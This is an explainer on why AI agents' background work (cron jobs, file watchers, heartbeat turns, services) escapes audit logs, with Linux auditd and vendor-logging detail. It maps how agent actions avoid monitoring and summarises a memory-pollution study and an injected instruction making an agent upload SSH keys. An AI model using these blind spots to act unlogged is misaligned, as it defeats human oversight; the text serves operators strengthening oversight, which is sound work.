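# Keeping autonomous agents observable: why background and scheduled actions can escape the main audit log

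## Agents, background jobs and audit logs

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop, with tools that let it change files, start programs and use outside services. As with any business software, its operator needs a record of what it changed to investigate faults, answer complaints and satisfy auditors. That record is often a single main log. But an agent system often consists of several programs, and the main log may cover only one of them.

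The need for such accounts is growing. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun et al., 2026) cites a Deloitte survey in which 74% of companies expected to make at least moderate use of agents within two years, but only 21% reported a mature governance model for them.

### The loop and the harness

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The software takes the user's request and builds a prompt, which is the text the model receives. The model then produces either a final message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command in this folder". If it produces a tool call, the software executes it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This can happen hundreds of times. When the model produces a final message, the turn ends and control returns to the user.

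The model only produces text. A program around it, which engineers call the harness, acts on that text, for example by reading or changing a file. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use the word for all the code that runs between one model call and the next, and they add that audit evidence is produced or lost there. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists logging among the harness's duties, along with executing tool calls, keeping memory and routing messages. In many systems, then, the harness writes the main log of its own work.

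An agent's effects are the changes it makes outside the model, such as creating a file, sending a message or altering a customer record. The operator is responsible for these effects, but the conversation does not reliably show them. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript of a run from its outcome. A flight-booking agent may end by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

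The end of a turn is also an unreliable sign that an agent's activity has stopped. Codex's default shell tool runs typed commands by starting new processes on the user's machine. The turn ends when the model stops producing tool calls, but a program started by an earlier call may still be running.

### Processes, services and cron jobs

A process is a running program. The operating system gives each process a number and records which process started it, called its parent. When an agent runs a shell command, the new process is a child of the harness, and anything the command starts is a further descendant. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitoring tool that uses these links to trace activity on a machine back to an agent. The tool tracks the creation of processes and keeps only events from the agent or its descendants. On Unix systems, a child can outlive its parent,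 and the system then assigns it a new parent.

A service, such as a web server, is a process that stays running and waits for work. The operating system typically starts it when the machine boots, so it can be active without anyone having typed a command.

Cron is the standard Unix program for starting commands at set times. Each cron job is a line in cron's table that gives a command and its schedule. The job's parent process is cron, so the harness has no part in starting it.

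Agent platforms have borrowed the word "cron", which causes some confusion. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant, and its *Scheduled tasks* documentation uses "cron" for a scheduler built into the platform's own server process. This scheduler wakes the agent at the right time and stores job definitions in its own file so that they survive a restart. An operator who checks only the machine's ordinary cron table should not expect to find those jobs.

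All of this is background work, meaning it runs outside the conversation or request that the operator is watching. OpenClaw's *Automation* describes scheduled jobs, scripts that run on particular events, and web requests from outside services that trigger the agent. It also describes a heartbeat turn, a run of the agent that a timer starts every 30 minutes by default. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can create scheduled tasks that run autonomously as full cloud sessions, with shell commands and connections to other services.

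Whether a single record covers all this work depends on the product and can change within months. In May 2026, OpenClaw documented a task ledger that automatically tracked all detached work so that users could inspect and audit it. By October, it had removed the shared ledger. Scheduled work still has a run history, but operators who had relied on the ledger had to look elsewhere, whether or not the agent's work had changed.

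### Logs, traces and audit logs

An ordinary log is a series of entries that a program writes about its own operation, mostly for debugging. Wang and colleagues describe agent logs as products of instrumentation, meaning code (wrappers, decorators, hooks) that developers attach to a running agent to capture what it does.

A log can have plenty of entries and still be hard to use. *The agent observability gap*, a developer's blog post, describes a run in which an agent modified 47 files in 12 directories, made three calls to outside services and ran the test suite twice, after which the build failed. The developer spent twenty minutes scrolling through terminal output, never found the cause and started over.

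A trace would have helped. It is a set of timed records that share an identifier, and each record identifies the step that caused it. The blog post proposes one identifier for each task and another for each tool call, with links from parent to child, so that a reader can follow a failed test back to the edit that broke it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) makes a stronger case for keeping the order of events. It attributes harm to the sequence of what the agent retrieved, what policy the software checked, which person it consulted and where the command ran, though any one entry may look harmless alone.

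An audit log has a different purpose. Its operator keeps it so that someone can later establish who did what, when and with what result, and that someone may be hostile, or may arrive a year afterwards. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) collects the fields that compliance guidance asks for:

- the identity of the agent and of the human who authorised it
- the data it accessed, and how sensitive they were
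- the operation it performed
- the result of any policy check
- a timestamp that nobody can alter unnoticed

The same guidance recommends that the software create the record when the event happens, because a record reconstructed at the end of a workflow is weaker evidence. Shah and Kathrotia add that the audit log should be kept in a separate store that the agent cannot modify.

When an operator facing a complaint opens a debugging log because there is no other record, that log is being used as an audit log without an audit log's protections. Putting "audit" in the file's name does not add them, and neither does logging more. Wang and colleagues conclude from 90 studies that even detailed logs do not necessarily amount to sufficient evidence.

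### Four questions about any effect

It helps to ask separately whether the effect was recorded, whether the operator can attribute it, whether anyone can trust the record, and whether anyone looked at it.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful treatment of this subject. It works back from the verdict an auditor has to deliver to five questions: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. The first, fourth and fifth correspond closely to recording, attribution and trust. Context and compliance also matter, but an auditor can't determine either for an action that is missing from the record.

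Nian and colleagues measure the share of relevant actions that appear in the record separately from the share of required fields preserved for each recorded action. The distinction is useful because a log may note that an agent queried a database but omit the query and the data it returned. The action then counts as covered under the first measure, but nobody can reconstruct it.

Attribution means linking an effect to the job, agent, instruction and person behind it. In one scenario, agent A delegates a task to agent B, which uses a third-party add-on to call an outside service that returns sensitive data. The log shows only B's call, not that A began the task or that the software picked the add-on during the run.

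They rank the trustworthiness of logs on four levels. At the lowest level, anyone with access can edit an entry undetected. At the second, programs can only add entries. At the third, each entry carries a mathematical fingerprint of the previous one, so a later change breaks the chain. Logs at the highest level have digital signatures that an outsider can verify. Only two of the earlier approaches they surveyed offered any tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records.

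Their five questions do not cover whether anyone looked at the logs. They come closest with a measure of the delay between a violation and its discovery, which they treat as a diagnostic to track once a system is already auditable. That is reasonable for their purpose of defining when an audit is possible, but an operator also needs someone or something to check the logs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks those who deploy agents to protect their logs against tampering and to run monitoring and alerts on the audit data.

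A good answer to one question doesn't guarantee a good answer to the others. A company could sign every entry its chat agent writes, making those entries trustworthy, but the log would still be badly incomplete if it had no entries for anything else on the machine.

### Two hundred effects in a day

Suppose a hypothetical system has four programs. A user opens a chat session with the agent, and cron starts a nightly script that emails customers. The agent has used a shell command to start a file watcher, which reacts whenever a file in some folder changes. The fourth program is a service that handles incoming web requests. The four programs cause 200 effects in a day, but only the chat session writes its effects to the main log.

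| Program | What starts it | Effects in the day | Effects in the main log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat session | A user | 120 | 120 |
| Nightly email script | Cron | 30 | 0 |
| File watcher | A shell command from the agent | 35 | 0 |
| Web request handler | The operating system, as a service | 15 | 0 |
| Total | | 200 | 120 |

Coverage is the share of effects in a period that have an entry in a given log. Here the main log covers 120 out of 200 effects, or 60%. It covers one in four programs and none of the 30 customer emails.

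All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 60% is the share of that day's effects that have an entry. The one in four indicates how much of the system still needs logging. The zero is the figure that matters when a customer complains about an email.

The first of these can easily mislead. If the chat session has a busy day and causes 240 effects while the other programs carry on as before, coverage rises to 240 out of 320, or 75%, although logging has not improved. If the operator instead makes the nightly script write to the main log, coverage rises to 150 out of 200, which is also 75%, but now every customer email has an entry. Logging the watcher rather than the script would raise coverage to 155 out of 200, or 77.5%, so an operator working towards a coverage target would do that first, even though the customer emails would still have no entries.

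The result therefore depends heavily on which actions are counted. Nian and colleagues restrict their measure to actions that bear on some policy, which helps, but somebody still has to decide which actions those are. If the only policy concerns messages to customers, this system's coverage is 0%. Nian and colleagues also concede that they have no empirical guidance on how high coverage needs to be.

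A more basic difficulty is that an operator with only the main log cannot tell whether its 120 entries are 60% of the day's effects or all of them. The example stipulates the total of 200, but a real operator would not have that figure. Estimating how many effects the log missed requires records from outside it.

We can ask the four questions about one of the 30 emails. The main log has no entry for it. The mail provider probably has a record, but that record may show only the company's account, which the chat session might also use. If the script kept its own log file in a folder the agent can write to, the operator would have reason to doubt the entry, because the agent could have changed it. The script could also send its emails every night for a month before anyone opened either record.

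The file watcher is a subtler case because it does appear in the main log. The agent started it through a tool call, and the harness logged the command, the time and a successful result, as it does for any tool call. That launch is one of the chat session's 120 effects. The watcher's 35 effects came later from a separate process, so the harness had no further tool call to log. Zheng and colleagues describe the same split, in which a monitor inside the application records a successful "execute script" call while a monitor on the operating system records a process writing to a file. An operator who searches the main log for the watcher will therefore find an accurate entry with no error, and may reasonably consider the matter closed.

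## Why a log covers only the code that writes to it

The file watcher has an entry in the main log because its launch went through the harness. Its later file changes bypassed the harness, so they have no entries. A line of code has to run to write each log entry. In a harness, that line usually sits next to the code that executes tool calls, so tool calls are logged reliably. A program that changes the same files or calls the same services by another path never runs that line. An application log therefore covers only actions that pass through the code that writes to it, though operators often treat it as covering everything done by an agent, an account or a whole machine.

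An audit log can omit an action even when nothing has failed. Anthropic documents a small example in its audit events for Claude Code. Sessions can reach approved outside services through an agent proxy, which adds the necessary credentials to each request. For some credentials, the proxy first performs an exchange, and Anthropic records one audit event per exchange. The proxy then caches the exchanged credential, so later requests that use the cached copy need no exchange and produce no audit event. If a session made 50 requests with one exchanged credential, the audit log would correctly hold a single event. An operator who wanted to count the requests would need the proxy's network events, which record them separately.

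### Calls that go around the harness

The hypothetical system with four programs has two routes to the mail provider. When the chat agent sends an email, the model produces a tool call, and the harness writes a log entry, then contacts the provider with the company's access key. The nightly script reads the same key from a settings file and contacts the provider itself. The provider accepts both requests because the key is valid. The harness writes no entries for the script's thirty emails because it didn't send them.

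Such a script is usually not meant to hide anything. A direct call is the shortest way to write it, and the agent may well have written it after a user asked for a nightly email. The harness's log would then have an entry for the creation of the script file but none for its nightly runs.

OpenClaw documents the same gap in its own product. The platform keeps an audit ledger of agent runs, tool actions and, if the operator asks for them, messages. According to OpenClaw's *Audit history* (July 2026), the code that records messages runs at two points: where an accepted incoming message reaches the main dispatcher, and where the shared delivery system finishes with an outgoing one. A plug-in that sends a message over its own connection bypasses the delivery system and leaves no record. A command-line process that sends a message with no recorder running also leaves no record. OpenClaw warns,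 "Absence of a row proves nothing." In November, OpenClaw's *Audit records* still listed plug-in and direct sends as uncovered.

The default settings widen this gap. Message records are off until the operator turns them on, so a fresh installation records no messages, whichever route they take. Turning the records on later does not add earlier messages. If the operator chooses to record only direct conversations, the log also omits any message that the software cannot prove was direct. Records can be lost even on the covered path, because a background worker writes them, and when its queue fills up it drops some and logs one warning. OpenClaw's `agent exec` command, which runs an agent once inside a script, by default deletes its temporary folder when it finishes, including the audit evidence.

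The ledger is still useful for debugging and operational review, which are the purposes OpenClaw offers it for. OpenClaw advises anyone who needs a complete archive for compliance to send data to an external system instead.

### One entry for a process that keeps running

A shell command run through the harness can also start actions that the log misses, as happened with the file watcher. The shell starts the watcher in the background and immediately returns exit code 0, the Unix code for success. The harness logs that code as the result, but it shows only that the shell started a background process. If the watcher overwrites the wrong folder an hour later, the log entry will still show success.

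Some harnesses do better by starting background commands through their own facility, which tracks the process. In the September 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Background tasks*, the status of a background command follows the live process even when the command prints nothing, so an operator can find out when the watcher stopped. But a complete record of the watcher's lifetime could consist of two entries, its start and its end, and would still omit the 35 file changes it made.

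The gap is larger when one harness starts another. OpenClaw can pass coding work to an outside harness, which runs its own loop and tool calls. Unless the outside harness calls back before each action, OpenClaw can confirm only that it submitted the prompt. It writes a receipt marked "unsupported", with a code for the missing callback, and does not record what the outside harness changed. This is more useful than the shell's 0 because the operator can at least search for the marked gaps. Filling them requires changing the connection between the two harnesses. According to OpenClaw, transcript text cannot replace the missing evidence.

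### Output that nobody receives

Many scripts have no log beyond what they print, so their record depends on what happens to that output. Unix cron emails anything a job prints to the job's owner. This made sense on shared machines where every user had a local mailbox, but many servers today have no mail program. Without one, cron on Debian and Ubuntu discards the output and records the discard in the system log. That log normally also records the job's start, so an operator can establish that the job ran but can't recover what it printed, including any error message.

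On another server, cron may deliver the output to a local mailbox that nobody has opened in years. An operator who watches only the main log cannot tell the two servers apart. The first server keeps no record of the output, so the operator can only start recording with the next run, for instance by directing the output to a file. On the second server, the operator can also recover the output of past runs from the mailbox, provided nobody has deleted it.

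Agent schedulers add more ways for a job to run without sending a message. According to OpenClaw's *Automations*, a job's output can go to a chat channel, a web address or nowhere. An agent can also end a scheduled run with `NO_REPLY`, meaning that nothing needs attention, and OpenClaw then sends no message. OpenClaw's *Manage automations* explains that the job's run history still records a reason for the suppression. So if no message appears in the chat channel, the run may never have started, or it may have changed a hundred files and had nothing to report.

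### Telemetry lost when a script exits

Programs often send their records over a network rather than writing them to a file. The libraries for OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for traces and logs, hold records in memory and export them in batches, either when enough have accumulated or when a timer expires. The OpenTelemetry specification has long set the default timer at 5,000 milliseconds for spans, which are the timed steps that make up a trace, and at 1,000 milliseconds for log records. The default batch size is 512.

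A few seconds of delay hardly matter for a server that runs for weeks, but they matter a good deal for the nightly script. Suppose it sends its 30 emails at ten a second and exits just before the three-second mark. It has produced 30 spans, so neither the 512-span threshold nor the five-second timer has triggered an export. Unless the script flushes its records, which means sending whatever is still in memory, none of the spans arrives. With a one-second timer, the exports after one and two seconds carry about 20 spans, and the last ten are lost. The span for the script as a whole ends last, so it is lost too, and the 20 exported spans point to a parent that the operator cannot find.

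A shorter delay reduces the loss, but only a flush prevents it. Some libraries flush automatically, and the Python library does so by default when a program ends normally. No library can flush when the operating system kills the process, which happens routinely when a strict time limit expires. For agent runs started by the machine's ordinary cron, OpenClaw's *How automations work* recommends a time limit that sends the process a stop request and then kills it 60 seconds later. This is sensible for a stuck run, but operators should expect gaps in the telemetry of runs that end this way, which are the runs most likely to need investigating.

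### OpenClaw's scheduled jobs and its task ledger

OpenClaw's scheduler combines several of these routes. When a job is due, the scheduler starts a run and records it in that job's history. Some jobs run in the agent's main session, the conversation the user normally sees. Others run in an isolated session with a new conversation and its own transcript. The result of an isolated run may appear in the chat as a message, but the steps that led to it are in the run's transcript, which the operator opens from the job's history.

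By default, OpenClaw removes the session entries of isolated runs after 24 hours but keeps the run history for seven days. An operator who investigates on the third day may find that a run took place and how it ended, but not the conversation that would explain it. The history is also limited to 2,000 rows per job, so a job that runs more often than about every five minutes reaches that limit before the seven days are up. At one run a minute, 2,000 rows cover about 33 hours.

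In September 2026, OpenClaw still had a task ledger that brought these runs together with other detached work. It contained a record for every scheduled run, every subagent (an agent that another agent starts to do part of a task) and every session in an outside harness. Ordinary chat turns created no record because the ledger was for work outside the chat. Heartbeat turns created none either, because OpenClaw classed them as turns in the main session, like chat, even though a timer started them without any user input.

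The ledger could record a run without notifying anyone. By default, OpenClaw sent a notice when a subagent finished. For scheduled jobs, the default policy was "silent" and the ledger sent nothing, because the scheduler delivered results separately. The ledger's check for failed deliveries also skipped silent tasks. The command for such checks, `tasks audit`, looked for tasks that were stuck, lost or inconsistent, and did not show what a task had changed.

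OpenClaw deleted most finished task records from its ledger after seven days. It kept records of "lost" tasks for only 24 hours. These were tasks for which the server could no longer determine what had happened, and an investigator would arguably want their records most. The record of a task marked as lost on a Friday evening would be gone by Monday morning. The run history for scheduled jobs had the same 24-hour limit for lost runs.

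According to the November documentation, the shared ledger no longer exists. OpenClaw now leaves each part of the platform to manage its own work.

| Kind of work | Task record in September | Ledger notice by default | Where to look since the removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subagent | Yes | When it finished | The subagent tools |
| Session in an outside harness | Yes | When it finished | The tools for such sessions |
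| Scheduled job | Yes | None | The job's run history |
| Heartbeat turn | No | None | Run history, after conversion to a scheduled job |

Operators could once check a single list to see what ran last night, but now they need several searches. However, OpenClaw has turned periodic heartbeat monitors into ordinary scheduled jobs, each with its own history. Background turns that the ledger left out now have run records, at least after the operator has run the repair command that converts older monitors.

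The audit ledger is the closest remaining thing to a shared index. It records agent runs and tool actions by default and keeps the entries for 30 days, but it doesn't store prompts, tool arguments or results. OpenClaw states that the ledger does not replace transcripts, run history or logs. In July, OpenClaw capped it at 100,000 rows. Each tool call adds one row when it starts and another when it finishes, so an agent making more than about 1,700 calls a day would reach the cap in less than 30 days.

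### What users could see of heartbeat turns

Heartbeat turns had no task record, but they left traces elsewhere. The best evidence of what this arrangement can lead to comes from a security experiment by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution*. They tested the OpenClaw version of 24 January 2026, which ran heartbeat turns in the same session as the user's conversation. If the agent read an email or a news feed during a heartbeat turn, the text entered the session's context and could influence later answers.

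The chat interface did not display the heartbeat prompt, the tool calls or their results. When the agent decided that nothing needed attention, it replied `HEARTBEAT_OK`, and OpenClaw withheld that reply too. By default, the user saw a message only if the agent raised an alert, though the session transcript could still contain the whole turn.

The researchers planted false information where the agent would read it during a heartbeat turn, then measured whether it affected later work. They built a closed copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, so no real users would see the planted posts. Five agents with different personas, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, went through nine scenarios about software versions, financial products and academic references. In the software scenarios, for example, a post recommended a version with a known security flaw. The posts contained ordinary misinformation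 rather than hidden commands to the agent.

When the user asked the question in the same session, the most credulous persona, "Bold", gave a misled answer in 61% of cases, and the "Skeptical" one did so in 17%. Both figures are for posts that appeared to come from a moderator and had only approving comments. Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the false information carried over to a new session. Between the heartbeat turn and the new session, the user did some unrelated work with the agent and, in most conditions, asked it to save its notes.

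| What the agent read, and what the user asked | Saved to long-term memory | Misled in a new session | Misled with web search available |
|---|---|---|---|
| One planted post, no request to save | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One planted post, casual request to note anything interesting | 26.7% | 17.8% | 11.1% |
| One planted post, explicit request to review the session and save useful findings | 91.1% | 75.6% | 42.2% |
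| One planted post among 20, same explicit request | 28.9% | 17.8% | 11.1% |

The explicit request to save strongly affected what the agent kept. It asked the agent to review "everything from today's session", which a user would naturally take to mean the conversation on the screen. For the agent, the session also included the heartbeat turn, so the user was asking it to preserve material that the interface had never displayed. The resulting memory file could be inspected, but its entries did not reliably identify where the information came from.

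The percentages in the table appear to come from only 45 runs, one for each combination of five agents and nine scenarios, so 91.1% would be 41 of those runs. The highest figures also come from directing the agent to a single planted post. When 19 harmless posts surrounded it, which is closer to ordinary browsing, the share of misled answers fell from 75.6% to 17.8%. All the agents used the same model. The "silent" in the paper's title describes what the interface displayed by default. Zhang and colleagues recruited no human participants, so they did not measure how many people would have opened the transcript or questioned an odd line in the memory file.

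A fix discussed in February 2026 would remove `HEARTBEAT_OK` turns from the session transcript. This might keep some unwanted text out of later answers, though Zhang and colleagues argue that it leaves the shared session in place. But the agent may have read mail or called tools before ending a turn with `HEARTBEAT_OK`, and pruning that turn would leave the operator with no record of those actions in the transcript. By October, OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* described chat history as hiding heartbeat prompts and routine acknowledgements, while the underlying transcript "can still contain those turns". An operator who relies on the transcript should check that the turns are still there.

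Other defaults have changed in the operator's favour. In May 2026, OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* listed "none" as the default destination for heartbeat messages. At that time, a heartbeat turn could use tools and raise an alert without creating a task record or reaching anyone. By October, the default was the owner's direct messages.

Some status information remains easy to misread. OpenClaw has a command that displays the last heartbeat event, but at the usual 30-minute interval, that is one of 48 turns a day. If a heartbeat turn starts background work and sends no update, its status is "skipped", with "background-work" as the reason. OpenClaw warns that this is not an all-clear. An operator who filtered out skipped turns as inactive would discard turns that had left work running.

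### What hosted products leave out of their organisation-wide logs

The vendor of a hosted agent decides which sessions reach the customer's audit log, and the customer has to check the documentation to learn which are excluded. Anthropic's business products are a useful example because Anthropic publishes the exclusions, and they have changed quickly.

Cowork is Anthropic's agent for general office work with files and connected services. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* stated that Cowork activity did not appear in audit logs, data exports or the Compliance API, which large customers use to retrieve records of use. Anthropic advised organisations that needed audit trails not to enable Cowork for regulated work. Customers could stream Cowork events to their own systems through OpenTelemetry, but Anthropic did not regard this as a replacement for audit logging.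 According to Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, the stream is empty until an administrator sets a destination.

Anthropic later closed most of this gap. By August, Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* had announced session transcripts for Cowork on desktop, web and mobile, and for Claude Code in the terminal and the desktop app. The coverage was in beta for Enterprise customers and excluded Claude Code on the web, Claude Code accessed through Anthropic's developer platform, and sessions that customers run through Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud services. If an agent did the same work in the terminal and on the web, only the terminal session would appear in the organisation's records. Claude Code's scheduled tasks can run in the cloud or on the user's own machine, so an operator should check whether each one is covered before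 relying on the transcripts.

Cowork's scheduled tasks raise a similar question, because its cloud sessions can run when the user's laptop is closed and no device is online. Anthropic's *Cowork for Team and Enterprise plans* now lists Cowork sessions as captured in the Compliance API. The older audit log export is less detailed. It covers the past 180 days and, according to Anthropic's *Access audit logs*, gives identifiers for chats and projects rather than their titles or content. Even with the organisation's complete export, an operator could therefore be unable to read what a user asked an agent to do.

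Claude Tag, an agent that works in an organisation's Slack channels, has a different gap. Its administrators get a page that lists scheduled work, saved memory and network events, and they can look up which member created each scheduled routine. But Anthropic states that there is "no per-action log of every task and who asked", so administrators don't have a list of what a routine did each time it ran.

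The network events record outbound requests, but they may not fill that gap completely. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Review what Claude Tag has done* stated that the export excluded Git traffic, which carries changes to code, and traffic over MCP, a common protocol for connecting agents to outside services. Git and MCP are two of the main ways a coding agent affects anything outside its own machine. The current documentation no longer lists these exclusions, but Anthropic calls the export "best effort" and warns that a request can go through without an entry. Anthropic advises administrators who need to know whether Claude contacted a particular service to check that service's own audit log as well and, if the customer's plan includes transcripts, to read the session.

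## What the operating system records and what its usual settings miss

Most of the gaps described so far arise because a program acts without running the code that writes the log. But every program has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. The kernel handles these requests the same way whether they come from the harness, a cron job or a forgotten file watcher. It could therefore record system calls from all four programs in the hypothetical system, whereas the main log covers only one program.

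The kernel keeps few audit records until somebody configures it. Many organisations copy their settings from published security guides written with human users in mind. Those settings leave out much of an agent's background work.

### What a kernel record contains

On Linux, the system calls that matter most to an operator are `execve`, which starts a program, `openat`, which opens a file, and `connect`, which opens a network connection. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that involves all three. A planted instruction directs a coding agent to run a script that uploads the user's private login keys and then does the work the user expected. The kernel's records show much more than the agent's own log, which has one entry with the script's name and exit code 0.

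| Event | What the record shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Program start | The shell started `scripts/sync_cache.sh` | Why the agent ran it |
| File opened | `curl` opened `/home/ubuntu/.ssh/id_rsa` | What the file contained |
| Network connection | `curl` connected to `drop.example.net`, port 443 | What data it sent |

A record normally also gives the process ID, the parent process ID, the user the process ran as and the result of the call. For connections, the kernel has the network address but not the host name, so Bühler and colleagues run a separate network monitor, Zeek, to supply the names.

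One record can represent many actions. Programs read and write so often that logging each call would overwhelm the log, so Linux's file rules check the permission a program requests when it opens a file. If the file watcher opened a file once and wrote to it 35 times, the operator would get one record. If the nightly script sent its 30 emails over one connection, the kernel would record a single `connect`, without the recipients.

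### Process accounting

Process accounting is the oldest of the kernel's recording facilities. Once an administrator turns it on, the kernel appends a short record to a file whenever a process ends. The record contains the program's name, the user, the start time, the running time and the exit status. Keeping these records adds little overhead, and they are enough to show that a program ran at 2 a.m. for three seconds and exited normally.

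Process accounting is less useful for establishing what ran. The record leaves out command-line arguments, so a script that cron starts as `python3 send_mail.py` appears only as `python3`, like any other script started with that command. It also leaves out the files the process opened and the network connections it made. And because the kernel writes the record when the process ends, a file watcher that has been running since March has no record yet.

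### The Linux audit system and its defaults

The Linux audit system offers more detail. The operator loads a set of rules, and the kernel compares system calls with them. When a call matches, the kernel produces a record, which a background program called auditd writes to disk. This rule covers every program start on a 64-bit machine:

`-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -S execve -k agent_exec`

`exit` means that the kernel applies the rule as the call finishes. `-S` gives the system call, `-F` adds a condition and `-k` attaches a searchable label. Most 64-bit machines can also run 32-bit programs, which number their system calls differently, so Grubb (2023) recommends in the manual page *audit.rules(7)* a second copy of each rule with `b32`. Linux programs can also submit file and network operations in batches through a newer interface, io_uring. The kernel checks these operations against a separate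 list of rules, so a rule on opening files needs a counterpart in that list.

The rules may have no effect even after the operator has loaded them. According to Grubb's *auditctl(8)* (2023), many systems come with the rule `-a never,task`, which exempts every new process from all the others. Distributors include it to avoid a slight slowdown. An operator can check for it by listing the loaded rules with `auditctl -l`. Removing it doesn't help with programs that are already running, because the kernel checks it only when it creates a process. A service that started under the rule should stay exempt until it restarts.

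Such a machine's audit log can still have many entries. The kernel passes on logins, authentication and some other events without any rule, because security regulations require them. The log contains no program starts, but an operator who finds entries from a minute ago could easily conclude that auditing works.

Records can also go missing when rules are in force. The kernel holds them in a queue until auditd reads them, and by default the queue has room for 64. If it overflows, the kernel discards records and, in the default failure mode, only prints a warning. This is a realistic problem for agents, since one that compiles a large project may start thousands of short processes in a few minutes. `auditctl -s` shows how many records the kernel has lost. If it has lost any, the absence of a record is weak evidence that nothing happened.

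### The login ID

The audit system has a field intended for attribution, the login ID, which appears in rules and records as `auid`. A process's ordinary user ID changes when someone switches account, for instance by using `sudo` to run a command as the administrator, but the login ID stays the same. In a mailing-list exchange, an administrator asked about a user who logs in with ID 1814 and then switches to an application account with ID 1776. Grubb replied in *auid?* (2013) that the login ID is the account with which the user entered the system and should never change during the session, so this user's login ID is 1814.

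A program that lets someone into the system sets the login ID through a module, and child processes inherit that ID, according to ManKier's *audit_setloginuid*. The module's manual, Linux-PAM's *pam_loginuid(8)*, restricts its use to entry points such as cron and the SSH server, which handles remote logins. Administrators should not add the module to `sudo`, because the login ID would then change to the account the user switched to.

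A process that does not descend from any login has no login ID. The kernel marks the ID as unset by storing −1 in an unsigned 32-bit field, so it appears in the log as 4294967295 (2³² − 1).

Linux systems typically number ordinary user accounts from 1000, so the guides use the condition `auid>=1000` to select users' actions. That condition alone would also match every service on the machine, because their unset IDs are stored as 4294967295. The guides therefore add a second condition to exclude unset IDs. The US Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) publishes security guides for many operating systems, known as STIGs. Its current rule for the `sudoedit` command on Ubuntu 24.04, as STIG Viewer's *V 270789* (2026) reproduces it, includes both `auid>=1000` and `auid!=-1`.

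The rules exclude services deliberately because, as Grubb (2016) explained in *Why exclude unset auid in STIG rules*, "user activity is the prime target". When his correspondent raised the possibility of a compromised service, Grubb replied that recording services as well could produce so many events that nobody would notice what a rogue employee did just before quitting, or that the organisation could keep only the last hour of logs. This argument is sensible if the threat is an employee at a keyboard, but it works less well for an agent, which may act on a user's instructions long after the user has logged out.

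### Five background jobs and a typical rule

Suppose an operator wants a record of every program start and adds the guides' usual conditions:

`-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -S execve -F auid>=1000 -F auid!=unset -k user_exec`

The kernel writes a record only if both conditions hold. The results below follow from how each program gets its login ID. In them, 1001 is the example ID of an ordinary user's account.

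| How the program starts | Login ID | 1000 or more? | Set? | Recorded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In user 1001's SSH session, with or without `sudo` | 1001 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| From user 1001's cron table | 1001 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| From root's cron table | 0 | No | Yes | No |
| As a service at boot | Unset (4294967295) | Yes | No | No |
| In a container that a boot-time service launched | Unset (4294967295) | Yes | No | No |
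| In a container launched directly from user 1001's shell | 1001 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Both cron results depend on cron using the login ID module, as Linux-PAM recommends. Without it, every cron job would inherit cron's own unset ID, and the rule would miss them all. Root, the administrator's account, has ID 0, and system accounts usually have IDs below 1000, so their cron jobs fail the first condition.

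A log entry discussed in *why auid always unset?* (Grubb, 2013) records a process whose login ID changed from unset to root at 17:45:01. Grubb took this for a root login, but one second past a quarter-hour is also when one would expect a root cron job to start, and the entry doesn't show which it was.

A container packages a program with its own files and a restricted view of the machine, but its processes run on the host's kernel and inherit their login ID from whatever launched them. Docker, for example, normally launches containers through a background service, which would leave the login ID unset. Logging in inside the container may not change this because, according to Linux-PAM, the kernel may refuse to overwrite the ID there. Linux-PAM's module then leaves the old value in place.

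An operator can check any of these cases directly, because each process can read its own login ID from `/proc/self/loginuid`. For a cron job, it is enough to add `cat /proc/self/loginuid` and save the output from one run.

In the hypothetical system, what the rule records depends on details that seem unrelated to logging. If a user starts the chat session from a terminal, the agent's commands have that user's login ID, and the file watcher inherits it. The rule then records the start of everything except the web request handler, provided that the email script is in the user's cron table rather than root's. If the operator makes the reasonable change of running the harness as a service that starts at boot, so that it comes back after a restart, the harness, all its shell commands and the file watcher have an unset login ID, and the rule no longer records their starts.

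The login ID can also be misleading when it is present. In 2014, an administrator noticed failed logins under one user's name with another person's login ID. Grubb (2014), in *AUID question*, suggested that someone with administrator rights might have restarted a service, which would then carry the login ID of whoever restarted it. Where systemd starts services, a restarted service should not inherit the administrator's ID because it is a child of systemd, but a service that someone launches by hand still would.

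Even a correct login ID identifies only an account. If a user runs a coding agent in their own terminal, the audit log records the same login ID whether the user or the agent deletes a file, and only the parent process differs.

### Rules that cover an agent's programs

The guides' `execve` rules apply only when a program's real user differs from its effective user, whose permissions the program has. The rule for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9, which STIG Viewer's *V 258176* (2026) reproduces, also requires the effective user to be root, as when an ordinary user runs `sudo`. It has no condition on the login ID. The Center for Internet Security's rule for Rocky Linux 10, in Tenable's *6.3.3.2 Ensure actions as another user are always logged*, excludes unset login IDs. An email script that runs as its own user doesn't match either rule, and neither does one that runs as root from root's cron table.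 An organisation can therefore pass an inspection against either guide and have no `execve` record of its nightly script from these rules.

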